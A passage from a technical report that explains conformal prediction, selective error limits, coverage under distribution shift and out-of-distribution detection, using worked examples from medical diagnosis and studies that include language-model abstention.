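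The number of cases needed also depends on the formula. Dong and Shinnou tried Hoeffding's limit, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where δ is the accepted chance of failure and n is the number of answers checked. It is easier to calculate but much looser when errors are rare. At δ = 5%, 299 answers without a mistake give a limit of about 7% with Hoeffding and 1% with Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding would need 14,979 answers without a mistake to reach 1%. On trivia questions with a target of 5%, six of the seven models had no usable threshold in any split with Hoeffding, while four had one in every split with Clopper–Pearson.

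Finally, the guarantee covers only what the grader counts as an error. For the trivia questions, a program counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the reference answer. In medicine, this kind of grading could accept "give 500 mg" when the reference answer is "give 50 mg", because the two sentences are similar.

### Sets that contain the true answer

Conformal prediction starts from a tolerated miss rate, a, such as 5%. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has three steps, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out for a classifier:

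1. For each of the n calibration cases, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cutoff.
3. For a new case, give every possible label a score in the same way, and put each label whose score is no higher than the cutoff in the set.

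With 99 calibration cases and a = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. A lesion the model rates as 95% mole gets the set {mole}, and one it rates as 55% mole, 30% melanoma and 15% something else gets {mole, melanoma}.

To prove the guarantee, we can score the new patient as if their true label were known. If the patient is exchangeable with the n calibration patients, this score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, ignoring ties, so the chance that it is among the lowest k is k/(n + 1). The set contains the true label whenever the score is no higher than the cutoff, and with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, the chance of this is at least 1 − a.

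The guarantee holds even when the model is poor. If its probabilities are random noise, the sets still contain the true label often enough, but only because they contain many labels. The guarantee also applies to numerical predictions, where the set becomes an interval. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found that intervals designed for 95% coverage achieved at least 94.6% on all seven of their datasets when the test cases resembled the calibration cases.

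The rank formula also gives a minimum sample size of 1/a − 1, where a is the allowed error rate. For 95% coverage, the minimum is 19 calibration cases, which puts the cutoff at rank 19, the highest score. With 18 cases, the formula still gives rank 19, which doesn't exist, so the set must include every possible answer. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 cases. Twelve cases are enough for 90% coverage but not for 95%.

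### Why 19 cases seem to be enough

Conformal prediction can guarantee a 5% miss rate with 19 cases, while certifying a 5% selective error takes 59, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Coverage with the set it actually has could be higher or lower. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the coverage distribution across calibration sets, while the lower tail of that distribution determines how often a hospital gets a bad set.

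With 19 cases and a 95% target, coverage will be below 90% for about one calibration set in seven, and below 85% for about one in 22. To be 95% sure that its own miss rate is below 5%, the hospital still needs 59 cases. The sample sizes differ because the guarantees differ, so a designer who compares the two methods by sample size alone will be misled.

Larger calibration sets make coverage more predictable. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of the coverage with n calibration cases is a(1 − a)/(n + 2). At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 1 point with 1,000. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that with 1,000 cases, coverage lies between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 cases for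 most purposes. Coverage among a clinic's next 50 patients will vary more, because 50 patients is a small sample. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the exact distribution for a group of any size.

Setting cases aside for calibration is a problem when there are few to train on. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using all the cases for both training and calibration. It adds the new patient to the training data with one candidate label, retrains the model, checks whether the patient's score is unusually high, and repeats this for each label. Retraining the model this many times for every patient takes a lot of computation, but compromises such as cross-conformal prediction take less. These methods still need at least 1/a − 1 cases, because that minimum comes from ranking the scores.

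Conformal risk control extends the idea to mistakes that come in degrees. A program that outlines tumours, for example, may miss 5% of a tumour or half of it. The method adjusts how generously the program draws its outlines until the average loss on the calibration set is at most

a − (1 − a)/n,

for losses between 0 and 1. With a = 10% and 1,000 cases, the program may miss an average of 9.91% of each tumour on the calibration set. With 20 cases, it may miss only 5.5%, and with nine it may miss nothing.

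Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Selective error can violate this requirement. In the ten-case table at the start of this report, it rose from 14% to 25% when a higher threshold reduced the share of cases answered from 70% to 40%. Selective error therefore needs limits like Clopper–Pearson's. Salem and colleagues call their method conformal risk control, although it uses the Clopper–Pearson limit.

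### When a large set becomes an abstention

A program can use a set of possible answers to decide whether to abstain. It answers if the set contains one label and refers the patient if there are several. An empty set, which occurs when no label scores well enough, is also a reason to abstain. For numerical predictions, Lawal and colleagues count an infinitely wide interval as an abstention.

Even when 90% of all the sets contain the truth, fewer than 90% of the single answers can be right. Mehrtens and colleagues show why with a test that has two possible results, benign and malignant. Both programs below have 90% coverage.

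| | Right single answers | Wrong single answers | Sets with both labels | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Program B | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

A set with both labels always contains the true label, so Program B gets its coverage from abstaining and is wrong every time it answers. In general, all the misses can fall among the single-label sets. If 10% of all sets miss the true label and half of all sets have one label, up to 20% of the single-label sets may be wrong.

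Real programs usually do much better than Program B. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on seven skin conditions, the single-label sets were right more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's confidence, which is higher for easier cases, and note that conformal prediction did not control the accuracy of these sets. They also found that several published medical studies had used single-label sets to select more accurate predictions, and they recommend limiting selective error directly instead.

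When there are few possible answers, the sets may not be much use for other purposes either. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets included both kinds, so a doctor couldn't use those sets to decide whether to treat the lesion.

### What an average hides

Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and the program's sets never include it. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 90.9% of the other patients, overall coverage is 0.99 × 90.9% ≈ 90%. The program then meets its target while missing every case of the disease. A limit on selective error has the same weakness.

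Milder versions occur in practice. In the tests on seven skin conditions, overall coverage met its target only because the sets covered ordinary moles more often than required, which made up for below-target coverage of all six other conditions, including melanoma.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each patient, so that among people with exactly the same measurements, the set would contain the truth 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examine the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019).

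A rough version of the argument uses a program that predicts the size of a patient's tumour a year from now. Consider the group of people whose measurements are almost identical to one patient's. If one person in a million belongs to this group, a calibration set of 1,000 people will almost certainly contain none of them. The data would then look the same whether tumours in this group stay small or grow enormous. A method that must be right for this patient in either case has to include both possibilities, and every other size as well. The interval must therefore be infinitely long on average, and this applies to nearly every patient when the measurements are continuous.

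Asking for less than a full interval doesn't necessarily help. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar results for the mean or median outcome of patients with given measurements. When the outcome is yes or no, such as relapse, that mean is the probability that a patient with those measurements will relapse.

A designer can get a guarantee from fewer cases by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, as a Gaussian process does, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being correct.

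### Guarantees for classes and groups

A more modest aim is to guarantee coverage within each disease. The program calculates a separate cutoff for each disease from the calibration patients who have it, and includes a disease in the set if its score passes that disease's cutoff. Coverage is then 95% among patients with melanoma and 95% among patients with moles, on average over calibration sets.

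Every disease now needs its own 19 cases. If a hospital has only 12 cases of a rare tumour, that label must go into every patient's set, even when the patient has an obvious mole. No set can contain just "mole", so a program that answers only when the set has one label will decline nearly everyone. At a 90% target, 12 cases are enough, but the cutoff is the worst of the 12 scores. If the program gave the rare tumour a probability of only 0.1% in one of those cases, it must include that label for every patient to whom it gives a probability of at least 0.1%. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with enough cases to calibrate each disease separately might do better to use them for training.

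Designers can also set a separate threshold for each group of patients or questions and limit the selective error in all of them. Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, from all questions to subjects to levels of difficulty within a subject. They calculate a Clopper–Pearson limit for each group, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups, and leave out any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases. The system first tries the threshold for the question's most specific group. If that group has no valid threshold, or the question doesn't pass it, the system tries the next broader group. It abstains if the question passes no group's threshold.

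They tested this on 1,172 school science questions with a target of 10%, using half for calibration and half for testing in each of 500 random splits.

| Model | Error rate if it always answers | One threshold: answer rate | One threshold: selective error | Group thresholds: answer rate | Group thresholds: selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 85% | 7.0% | 48% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 70% | 6.7% | 48% | 2.0% |
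| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 29% | 5.4% | 8% | 2.5% |

The group thresholds lowered the answer rate by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. With one threshold, the test error exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of splits, about twice the 5% that Salem and colleagues allowed. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for a set of any size. More likely, it happened because they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of tries. Chance variation in the test half would also put some splits above 10% even when the true error rate was lower.

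Group thresholds help when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set that was half hard. A single threshold exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while a separate threshold for each difficulty level never did. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, a single threshold exceeded the target in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama, and separate thresholds did so in 2% of trials for each model.

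Small groups still benefit little from this. With five groups, the correction reduces the accepted chance of failure to 1% per group, so certifying a 10% selective error takes 44 answers without a mistake. A group of 30 is therefore large enough to enter the tree but too small to get its own threshold. Its questions use the threshold of a broader group, and the guarantee applies to the average of that broader group. For a patient with the rare tumour, the broader group might be everyone with a skin lesion, nearly all of whom have moles.

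## What happens to the guarantee when the cases change?

The guarantees in the last section hold only while new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients. Hospitals replace their scanners, take in patients from other regions and revise how they define diseases, and any of these changes can break the guarantees. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the calibration cases and current cases.

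### Three things that can change

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. If the skin program moves from a student clinic to a nursing home, it will see older skin and different lesions, but a patient of a given age whose lesion has a given appearance may be just as likely to have melanoma as before.

The outcomes can also become more or less common, which is called label shift. Suppose 40% of lesions at a specialist clinic are cancers, compared with 2% in general practice, and that both cancers and benign lesions look the same in the two places. A lesion with a 50% chance of being cancer at the clinic has only about a 3% chance in general practice, so a program that still reports 50% there is badly wrong.

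Finally, the relation between input and outcome can also change when a measuring device ages. One dataset used by Lawal and colleagues comes from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian road. Winter weather and ageing changed how its readings related to the true carbon monoxide level. For each type of measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, so a check for unusual values would have found very little.

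### How far can coverage fall?

The size of a shift can be expressed as the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of the old population that one would have to replace to get the new one. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that the program's sets contain the true answer for 90% of patients and the distance is 0.3. In the worst case, the 30% of patients who leave were all covered and the 30% who replace them are all missed, so coverage drops to 60%. In general, with a tolerated miss rate a and a distance d, coverage is at least

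1 − a − d.

This simple bound assumes that the calibration cases all come from one population and that the new patient is independent of them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that also allows for gradual drift and for cases that depend on each other. It is looser when the cases are independent, because its penalty for each calibration case can be as high as 2d − d². At a distance of 0.3 that is 0.51, which lowers a 90% guarantee to 39%. They also prove a tighter version that compares only the scores used to build the sets. If a new camera changes the background of a picture and the program ignores backgrounds, the scores and the coverage stay the same.

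Most shifts reduce coverage by less than the worst case. Suppose a program covers 92% of healthy patients and 72% of cancer patients. If 10% of patients have cancer, overall coverage is 90%. If the share rises to 40%, the distance is 0.3 and coverage falls to 84%, far above the worst-case bound of 60%. A hospital can rarely calculate the distance, because it depends on the new patients' outcomes as well as their measurements. With many measurements per patient, the distance can also be close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

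Selective error, the error rate among answered cases, is more sensitive than coverage to changes in the cases. Suppose a program answers half of all cases and gets 5% of those wrong, so 2.5% of all patients receive a wrong answer. Replacing 10% of the patients can raise that share to 12.5%, which is 25% of those who receive an answer. The fewer cases a program answers, the more a small group of confident mistakes can raise its selective error.

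### How much coverage do real shifts cost?

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) uses the COVID-19 pandemic to test how the same shift affects different tasks. The eight tasks used supply-chain records and included predicting a customer's payment terms and the office that would handle a sale. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records. The target was 90% coverage, and the figures are averages over 50 training runs.

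| What the model predicts | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards | Points lost | Reliance on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 91% | 14% | 77.1 | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 94% | 22% | 71.6 | 51% |
| Sales group | 84% | 12% | 71.2 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91% | 73% | 18.5 | 49% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95% | 84% | 11.3 | 29% |
| Plant | 92% | 81% | 10.6 | 24% |
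| Delivery terms, per order | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 24% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 43% |

Each calibration set had more than 35,000 cases, so small samples can't explain the losses. In the worst tasks, the models became more confident as they became less accurate, and their prediction sets shrank. A rule that abstains when a prediction set contains several labels would therefore have given little protection.

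Three standard tests for shift flagged all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to how much coverage each task lost (a rank correlation of 0.19 at most, where 1 would be a perfect match). Because the tests flagged the sales office and payment terms tasks alike, nobody could use them to decide which model to switch off.

Lee found that lost coverage is better predicted by how heavily a model relies on its single most important feature (last column). For shipping condition and sales group, this feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and test periods. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the rank correlation between reliance and lost coverage was 0.85. But the sales office model relied heavily on one feature and lost almost no coverage, and among the eight supply-chain tasks the relation was weak for random forests and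 neural networks. High reliance is a reason to look closely at a model before using it, but a low value doesn't show that the model is safe.

Coverage also fell sharply in a small medical study. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using 279 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and calibrated them on another 60, with a target of 90% coverage. On 61 more patients from the same hospital, four models had coverage between 92% and 98%, and the fifth had 80%. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, all five had coverage between 21% and 25%.

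Several things had changed at once. The disease was present in 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of the American ones, and seven of the 24 measurements were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. One model gave every Boston patient the same diagnosis and was right for 23.7% of them, the accuracy it would get by diagnosing everyone with the disease. All five models had separated ill from healthy patients perfectly on the Indian test set, so perfect results at one hospital reveal little about how a model will perform at another. The test was deliberately harsh and used a small demonstration dataset, so it doesn't show how much coverage a well-prepared transfer between hospitals would lose.

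Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage fell below the target on slides from two other clinics. It also fell when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue. A hospital can easily overlook this second change, because each image looks the same as before.

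In an engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven datasets. They tested the methods first on familiar cases, then on a different mix of cases that still overlapped with the training data, and finally on cases with little or no precedent, such as ships moving faster than any in the training data. With the different mix, average coverage fell only modestly for most methods, but for ten of the 12, coverage in the worst-served subgroup was another 5 to 10 percentage points lower. On the unprecedented cases, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%.

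In one dataset, models learned how much heating buildings need from designs with windows of up to 25% of the floor area, then predicted the heating needs of designs with 40%. Methods based on decision trees repeated what they had learned at 25%, and their intervals contained the true value in only 2% to 4% of cases. Calibration didn't help, because it widened the intervals by an amount that had been right for the designs with smaller windows. Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, did better on average, but their intervals were sometimes absurdly wide. On data about ship engines, one version covered every case with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of possible values.

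More careful tuning on the old data didn't solve the problem. Lawal and colleagues found that improvements on held-out familiar cases carried over to other familiar cases but had almost no correlation with performance on unprecedented ones (0.04).

Exchangeability can also fail because of how a team draws its calibration set. Some of the data came from jet engines, each with many successive readings. When readings from the same engine appeared in both the training and calibration sets, coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when all of an engine's readings were kept in one set. The model predicted the calibration readings more accurately than it would readings from a new engine, because it had been trained on other readings from the same engines. The same could happen if a hospital has several images of each patient and splits its data by image instead of by patient.

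### Abstention can still help

A confidence threshold can lose its guarantee while ranking answers by confidence remains useful. If a change in the cases doubles the error rate at every level of confidence, the promised error rate of 5% becomes 10%, but the least confident answers are still the best ones to withhold.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to detect abnormalities in digestive tract images. They used 837 images of one size for training and validation, and tested the networks on 5,909 images of other sizes. Accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 96.6% in a separate test with randomly divided images. When the system answered only the 25% of cases with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy rose to 85.2%.

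Most of the gain came from healthy tissue. Among the answered cases, the system correctly cleared 98.5% of normal images but caught only 61.1% of abnormal ones, up from 46.1% when it answered everything. These figures imply that about 200 of the roughly 220 remaining errors were missed abnormalities. Those are the more dangerous mistake in screening, so the 85.2% is less reassuring than it sounds. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues suggest setting the answer rate so that the system catches at least a minimum share of abnormal cases. That requires labelled images from the place where the system will be used.

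Abstention worked better on liver scans. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three kinds of network to outline tumours, using scans from 103 patients treated for one type of liver cancer. They then tested the networks on 133 patients from two outside datasets. In the larger one, which had 118 patients, the best network failed completely on 28.8% of scans, meaning that it drew no outline or drew one that didn't touch the tumour. Complete failures fell to 7.2% when it answered only the 70% of cases it was most confident about, and to zero when it answered only the top 50%.

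Much of the early improvement came from 22 scans in which the network had marked no tumour. These were deferred first, and a simple check for empty results would also have caught them. Below an answer rate of about 80%, deferring the least confident cases removed further failures that this check would have missed. At an answer rate of 70%, the deferred tumours had a median volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL for the rest. Tumours smaller than 5 mL made up 1.9% of the training cases and 31.4% of the outside ones, so the deferred cases were mostly of a kind that was rare in training, and radiologists would still have to find those tumours.

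A third network, a transformer, was much harder to protect. In the scans where it failed completely, the highest tumour probability it gave averaged about 98%, compared with 41% to 46% for the other two. Its threshold also transferred badly. Kutlu and colleagues set thresholds on the smaller outside dataset, which had 15 patients, and applied them to the larger one. The transformer answered 41% of cases instead of the intended 70%, while the other two networks answered 8 to 13 percentage points more than intended.

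Abstention stops helping when a model's ranking of patients fails too. On the Boston patients, Eniolade's models did little or no better than chance at ranking ill people above healthy ones. One model abstained on 53% of the patients by returning an empty set, and was right about only 48% of the others.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If a hospital knows how its inputs have changed, it can make the calibration set resemble the new patients. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by how many times as common such cases are in the new population as in the old one. If people over 80 make up 5% of the old population and 50% of the new one, each gets a weight of 10. For a 90% target, the cutoff is the lowest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the new patient's weight,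 which the method assigns to an infinitely high score because the patient's true score is unknown.

Weighting the calibration cases restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are exact. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aircraft wing noise. After they artificially shifted the inputs, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of cases, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. But the weighted coverage varied more between trials, because a few heavily weighted cases determined most of the result.

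A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases a weighted set is worth is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Suppose a hospital has 200 calibration patients. The 10 who are over 80 each get a weight of 20, and the other 190 each get a weight of 0.1. The weights sum to 219 and their squares sum to about 4,002, so the effective sample size is 219² / 4,002, or about 12 patients.

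These weights also imply that over-80s make up about 91% of the new patients. When one of them arrives, that patient's weight is 20 out of a new total of 239, or 8.4%. A 90% target allows 10% of the weight to lie above the cutoff, so the program can still give a limited set of answers. A 95% target allows only 5%, so the set must include every possible answer, and the program would abstain on all over-80s, about 91% of its patients.

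With a target of 95%, Lawal and colleagues observed this effect on their seven datasets when the mix of cases changed but still overlapped with the old one.

| Dataset | Calibration cases, by the formula | Share of cases declined | Coverage on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Heating of buildings | 12 | 54% | 94% |
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% |
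| Ship engines | 130 | 0% | 94% |
| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% |
| Jet engine wear | 203 | 1% | 96% |

The weighted method declined to answer 85% of the unprecedented cases on average, and 98% in the five datasets where the new cases lay entirely outside the old range. Declining is the right response when there is no relevant evidence, but the method sometimes answers anyway. For concrete older than any in the training data, it answered about 3% of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of those.

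Hospitals usually have to estimate the weights, typically by training a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. Using estimates may matter less than one would expect. When Lawal and colleagues used exact weights instead of estimated ones, the method declined slightly more cases (28% compared with 26%). *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights can make the coverage less variable than exact ones. The main constraint is the number of calibration cases that resemble the new patients, which better weights can't increase.

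The effective sample size also depends on which cases have the large weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a tiny group has a weight of about 21 and everyone else about 0.99. According to the paper, a guarantee scaled by the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, so 2,100 cases would count as 100. The rule of thumb gives about 1,750. A designer who scales by the largest weight could therefore abandon a usable calibration set. However, the 1,750 figure describes the whole population and is little guide to coverage in the tiny group.

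Reweighting also works for label shift if the hospital knows how common each disease now is. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest taking the frequencies from recent patient records. But if the rare tumour becomes ten times as common, the hospital has to give the same 12 calibration cases ten times the weight. Weights based on inputs can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as with the ageing sensor, because the old cases no longer show which outcomes go with which inputs.

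For gradual change of an unknown kind, Barber and colleagues use weights that depend only on a case's age. For example, each case might count 1% less than the one after it. By the rule of thumb, even an endless record counts as only about 199 cases. But the method keeps its full guarantee if nothing has changed, and loses little of it if recent cases resemble the next one.

### When the mix of groups is unknown

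A hospital may know which groups of patients exist without knowing how many of each will arrive. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a second classifier to estimate the probability that a new case belongs to each group, then weight the calibration cases by those probabilities. If a patient has a 70% chance of belonging to one group and a 30% chance of belonging to another, the calibration cases from those groups receive 70% and 30% of the weight.

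In a test on photographs from 26 groups, combined in 100 different mixtures, the target coverage was 95%. Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target in some mixtures, while the new method met it in all of them. Calibrating for the hardest group also met the target every time, but its coverage was far above 95%, so its prediction sets were larger than necessary.

Another version needs no group labels. It keeps the 10% of calibration cases that most resemble the new one and gives the closest matches the most weight. It met the target in most but not all mixtures. Wang and colleagues also used it to flag false answers from Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on a changing mix of trivia and mathematics questions. The share of false answers caught stayed closer to the target than with ordinary calibration.

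All these versions assume that every group in the new population appears in the calibration set. They also assume that the estimated group membership is right on average, which is hard to check for a group of 12.

### Recalibrating on local cases

The most direct fix is to collect labelled cases at the new site and recalibrate. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the new clinics, and coverage returned to its target. Recalibration works for any kind of shift as long as later patients resemble the new calibration set, but each site needs its own labels. A hospital needs 59 correct answers in a row to certify a 5% selective error, and it may not see 59 patients with a rare disease in a decade.

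Recalibration also doesn't make a model better at classifying cases. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues applied temperature scaling using some of the shifted images. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 17 percentage points to about 4, but the network was no better at telling normal tissue from abnormal. A hospital would get better calibrated probabilities but would still need to send many cases to a doctor.

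Retraining on recent data can improve the model itself, though Lee's results were mixed. Quarterly retraining raised coverage by 19 points for shipping condition and 16 for payment terms, but by only 2 for sales group, where coverage had been zero in that test. These figures come from a single training run, and only the gain for shipping condition was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

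Unlabelled cases are easier to obtain than labelled ones, and a system can calibrate on them by treating its own predictions as the labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) shows that the simple form of this method fails because it counts the system's errors as correct answers, so the cutoff is too strict and coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy. The paper replaces the system's least certain predictions with random labels, which raises the cutoff and enlarges the prediction sets.

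With an 80% coverage target and heavily distorted pictures of handwritten digits, the old calibration set gave 23.9% coverage, and the label-free method raised it to 52.5%. With mildly distorted photographs in 100 categories, the method raised coverage from 75% to 93%, but the average prediction set grew from 4.5 labels to 15.2. Calibration with true labels reached the target with an average of 5.8. Without true labels, the system can't measure how large the sets need to be, and in these tests it sometimes made them far too large and sometimes too small.

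### Updating from feedback

If a system learns the true outcome soon after each prediction, it can correct itself as it goes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple way to do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The system keeps a working miss rate, which it uses to build the next set, and updates it after every case:

new rate = old rate + γ(a − m).

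Here, a is the target miss rate, m is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, making the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. The rate is stable when there is one miss for every nine successes.

The method controls the long-run miss rate under any shift in the cases. If the working rate falls below zero, the system includes every possible answer and cannot miss, which limits how far misses can exceed the target. If the working rate starts at 10%, the system can have at most about 11 more misses than the target allows, however long it runs. Over 1,000 patients, the miss rate is therefore at most about 11%.

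One criticism is that the method may reach its average coverage by alternating between sets that are too small and sets that are too large. Gibbs and Candès tested a later version for this in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). They grouped predictions by the working miss rate at the time and found coverage close to 90% in nearly all groups, so in those data the method was tracking the shift and not merely making up for past errors.

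Updating can also be slow after a sudden change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes revising past predictions as new data arrive, so that old errors reflect the current model. In one simulation with an abrupt shift and a 90% coverage target, this method achieved 90.5% coverage with intervals averaging 2.9 units wide. Four other methods achieved 91% to 96% coverage, but their intervals were 3.9 to 6.3 units wide.

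Restoring coverage doesn't always make the prediction sets useful. Adaptive updating raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points in Lee's three worst tasks, but Lee judged only the shipping condition model still usable, with sets containing about 30% of 45 labels. For sales group, the sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. A hospital that received sets that large would in effect be getting abstentions.

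This method is a poor fit for rare diseases because it learns from past misses, and outcomes may take months to arrive. If the system updates on all patients together, it can meet its target even when most of the misses occur in the rare group. If it keeps a separate working rate for the rare tumour, starting at 10% with a step of 0.01, it could miss all of the first 12 patients before the rate fell below zero. A larger step would react sooner, but a single miss could make the next set too large to use.

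## Can a model recognise a case unlike any it has seen?

Even if a hospital's patient population stays much the same, a patient may have a disease that none of the diagnostic program's labels covers. Any diagnosis the program gives this patient will be wrong, so it should abstain. Many systems are designed to do this by detecting unfamiliar inputs, which the literature calls "out-of-distribution".

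A detector scores how unfamiliar each case looks and flags the cases above a threshold. Researchers usually report its AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one, which would be 50% if the detector were guessing. They also report the share of unfamiliar cases it misses when the threshold lets 95% of familiar cases pass.

### Crude outliers and near misses

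A holiday photograph uploaded to a program that reads brain scans is a crude outlier. A brain scan that shows a disease missing from the training data is a near miss. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides tests of both kinds for a program that separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease. Its near misses include brain scans with strokes or tumours, and its crude outliers are scans of the heart and abdomen. A rare disease that resembles a common one is also a near miss, and is usually harder to recognise as unfamiliar than a large brain tumour.

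Detectors often do well on obvious outliers. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy at separating 50 brain scans from 50 other images, such as photographs. The test included no damaged scans or brain CT scans, which would be harder to spot.

Some crude outliers still go undetected. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* describes a network that identifies organs in CT scans. Its uncertainty score had an AUROC of 98% for detecting photographs of skin but only 73% for detecting microscope images of tissue. The test shrank every image to 28 by 28 grey pixels, and at that size some tissue looks a bit like a CT scan.

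### What the detectors measure

The detectors that need the least computation reuse the classifier's output. They flag a case if its highest class probability or its highest raw score is low. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels applies. Such detectors would flag a familiar lesion that looks halfway between a mole and a melanoma, but pass a new kind of tumour with the typical features of a melanoma. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on photographs in 1,000 categories. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the detectors also passed an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

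Other detectors measure how far a case lies from the training examples in the network's internal features. These distance scores ranked ordinary mistakes poorly, as an earlier section described, but they were designed to spot unfamiliar cases. They can fail at this too, because a network learns mainly the features that help it separate its own labels. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and the distance score's AUROC was 54%.

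Even when the network has learned useful features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. On larger networks, Li and colleagues kept only the features that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set could make detection worse on another, so a designer would need to know in advance what the new cases will look like.

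A third approach estimates how probable the input is among familiar cases, but not how probable it is among unfamiliar ones. Suppose a blood measurement in familiar patients follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown disease shifts the average to 2. Readings of +2 and −2 are equally improbable in familiar patients, so the detector gives them the same score. Yet a reading of +2 is about 7 times as probable in patients with the new disease as in familiar patients, while a reading of −2 is about 1/400 as probable. The detector should therefore treat high readings as suspicious and low ones as reassuring for this disease, and do the opposite for a disease that lowers the reading.

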